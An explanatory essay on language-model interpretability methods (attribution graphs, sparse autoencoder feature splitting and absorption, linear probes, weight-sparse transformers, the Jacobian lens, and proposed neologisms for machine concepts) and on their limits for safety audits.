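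A circuit is harder to read than a list of weights because the reader has to follow a chain of features, each of which may have several causes. Lindsey and colleagues describe the complexity behind even simple answers as massive, and warn that the mechanism almost always involves more than their account covers.

An auditor who found a feature for deception in a graph would have a reason to investigate. But Lindsey and colleagues say that their method would very likely miss important safety-related calculations, so an audit that found no problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

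### Features that split or absorb one another

Better labels can't help if the features don't match the ideas that people need. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them, but each feature was active for only some. The features also became narrower as the dictionary grew.

Researchers call this feature splitting. Each feature may still make sense, perhaps as a different context in which someone would use "during". But a person who wants to know why the model chose the word has to find all the features and recognise that they belong together.

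Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding to some of its examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Ameisen and colleagues note that this could produce a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

The sparsity penalty can keep a general city feature off for New York. Suppose that the activity for a city is (1, 0) and that New York adds (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). With one feature for each part, both have a strength of 1, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.20. A single New York feature pointing halfway between them can replace both at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 0.14. Both descriptions reconstruct the activity perfectly, so training leads to the one with the lower penalty.

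A developer who used the city feature to detect mentions of American cities would then miss one of the most commonly mentioned cities. Similarly, a feature for dangerous chemistry could be inactive for a particular poison that had its own feature. Looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap, because the missed cases aren't among them.

A smaller dictionary splits features less but captures less of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues argue that people need different levels of detail at different times, which a flat list of features can't provide. They hope other researchers' "Matryoshka" autoencoders will help by keeping general and specific features in the same dictionary. Another proposal is to train a second autoencoder on the first one's features to find what they have in common.

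*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of a 2024 study, cites work on whether sparse autoencoders learn combinations of features instead of basic ones, and on features they were expected to learn but didn't. So if an autoencoder hasn't learned a feature, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Detecting a known problem or finding an unknown one

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly at some practical tasks. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have found them weak at classification and at steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting a feature.

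For classification, the natural alternative to an autoencoder's features is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activity to detect one property, like the classifier that TCAV trains to recognise stripes. Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful requests and has 1,000 labelled examples. A probe can use all the information in the activity and is fitted to the labels. An autoencoder is trained without those labels, and its features leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct. If it has also split "harmful" into 40 features, the developer has to find and combine them.

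Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the practical objection more broadly in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If researchers had really found high-level concepts of safety inside models, they ask, wouldn't the teams that train models to be safe already be using them?

Lindsey and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is thinking of a hypothesis. Simple tools such as probes may be enough once someone has one. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break could make the model write a second line ending in "habit" instead.

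This is a good example of something that a probe for harmful requests would never reveal. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't record their expectations in advance or compare methods blind, so the evidence that features lead to better hypotheses is still informal. They also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

An auditor of the pneumonia model would have to think of asthma before training a probe for it, whereas a dictionary of features might reveal it to an auditor who wasn't looking for it. Once the auditor knew about the problem, a probe would probably be better for monitoring it.

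### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model that is easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study by OpenAI, forces most of a model's weights to be zero during training. This limits how many connections the model has, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once.

The researchers chose simple tasks and, for each task, removed as much of each model as they could without making it fail. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predict text about as well overall. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

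With this method, the reader studies the model itself instead of a replacement that may behave differently. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by trying to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained, unlike the weights in ordinary models. But one weight can play different roles in different circuits, so its explanation for one prompt may not apply to another.

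The main drawback of sparse models is that companies would have to train them specially, and they are less capable than ordinary models. OpenAI's researchers therefore also tried "bridges", which convert activity between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. If the bridges are faithful, a person could learn about the ordinary model by reading the sparse one. But the fidelity problem would then return, because the reader would again be relying on a substitute. Circuit size is also only a proxy for understanding. A circuit with 50 connections is easier to read than one with 800, but 50 is still well above the four interacting variables that Halford's participants could handle.

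### Internal activity described in words

Researchers can also avoid labelling features by translating a model's activity directly into words from its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, treats activity from partway through a network as if it came from the final layer. This produces a list of words, but it works poorly in earlier layers, where the network represents information differently.

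*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with what it calls the Jacobian lens. If h is the activity at one layer and token, the lens gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J describes how a small change in h affects the final layer, at that token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W_U is the table the model uses to convert final-layer activity into words, and the other two steps rescale the numbers. The average identifies words that h generally makes the model more likely to produce, even if the model isn't about to produce them.

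In one test, the researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the text the model was writing.

This method gives readers much shorter lists. The researchers estimate that about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at once in the middle layers, compared with 235 transcoder features per token in Haiku. Several of the 25 words may refer to one idea, such as "ocean", "whale" and "fish" after the model reads "shark". Each list covers only one token at one layer, so a long prompt still produces thousands of lists.

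The lists are short largely because they leave so much out. The active directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and most sparse autoencoder features lie outside them. The missing part matters less for some purposes than these figures suggest. The researchers split the activity for a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest, then tried using each part to change the model's answer about which sport, country or other item it had in mind. The readable part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation, but it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

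For other purposes, what the lens leaves out is essential. A model correctly supplied an adjective where a passage required one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech, even though the model used that property in both cases. Removing the strongest readable directions also made accuracy on two-step questions collapse but hardly affected judgments of whether a text was positive or negative. Someone reading only the lens could therefore miss the reasons for routine decisions, which may include the ones an auditor cares about.

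Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic lens can only show concepts that are a single token, such as "nine" but not "blood pressure". Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, but *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Old words or new ones

The Jacobian lens and automatic labels translate what happens inside a model into words people already know. Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words can't be enough, because people and models divide the world into different concepts. They propose neologisms, new words for concepts that so far only people or only models have.

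Hewitt and colleagues accept that their opponents may be right that existing language can describe anything if the description is long enough, but they consider this impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea each time, and they couldn't easily form words such as "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that a complete map of a model's features would solve the problem. Biologists have mapped every connection in a tiny worm's nervous system, but the map alone hasn't explained how the worm works.

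A new word could also keep people from assuming that a feature matches the human concept it is named after. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity matched whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call it something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

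To show how a new word could work, the researchers added one at a time to Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the new word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses. Two of the words taught Gemma human ideas. One made it much better at writing responses of a requested length. The other made its answers more varied, which the researchers tested by asking it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. Ten random guesses would give a 69% chance, and Gemma came much closer to that with the new word.

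The third word worked in the other direction, so that a person could use it to find out what Gemma treats as good. It stood for responses that Gemma itself scored highly. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not good". On average, Gemma scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. This difference is modest, and none of the three experiments tested whether a person had learned what a new word meant.

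The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They showed examples of these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title, according to Hewitt and colleagues. All four improved at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

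The study had only four participants, so it can show that such learning is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The players improved on positions chosen to represent the concepts, which does not show that they would win more games or could predict AlphaZero's moves. They were also among the people best prepared to learn, because chess masters already recognise thousands of patterns and can connect a new one to them. Hewitt and colleagues similarly say that a useful new word has to refer to something just beyond what its learner already understands.

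Most readers of explanations are in a weaker position. An unfamiliar name can slow them down, as it did in the experiments with aliens, so a new word is worth learning only if it comes up often. A doctor who uses the same model every day might learn a name for a pattern the model relies on, much as doctors learn the names of syndromes. But a patient who sees one prediction would do better with a longer description in ordinary words.

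The same test rules out naming most of the features in a large dictionary. Hewitt and colleagues say that successful words are general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. The features for "during" became narrower as Anthropic's dictionary grew, so a word for each would apply in fewer situations.
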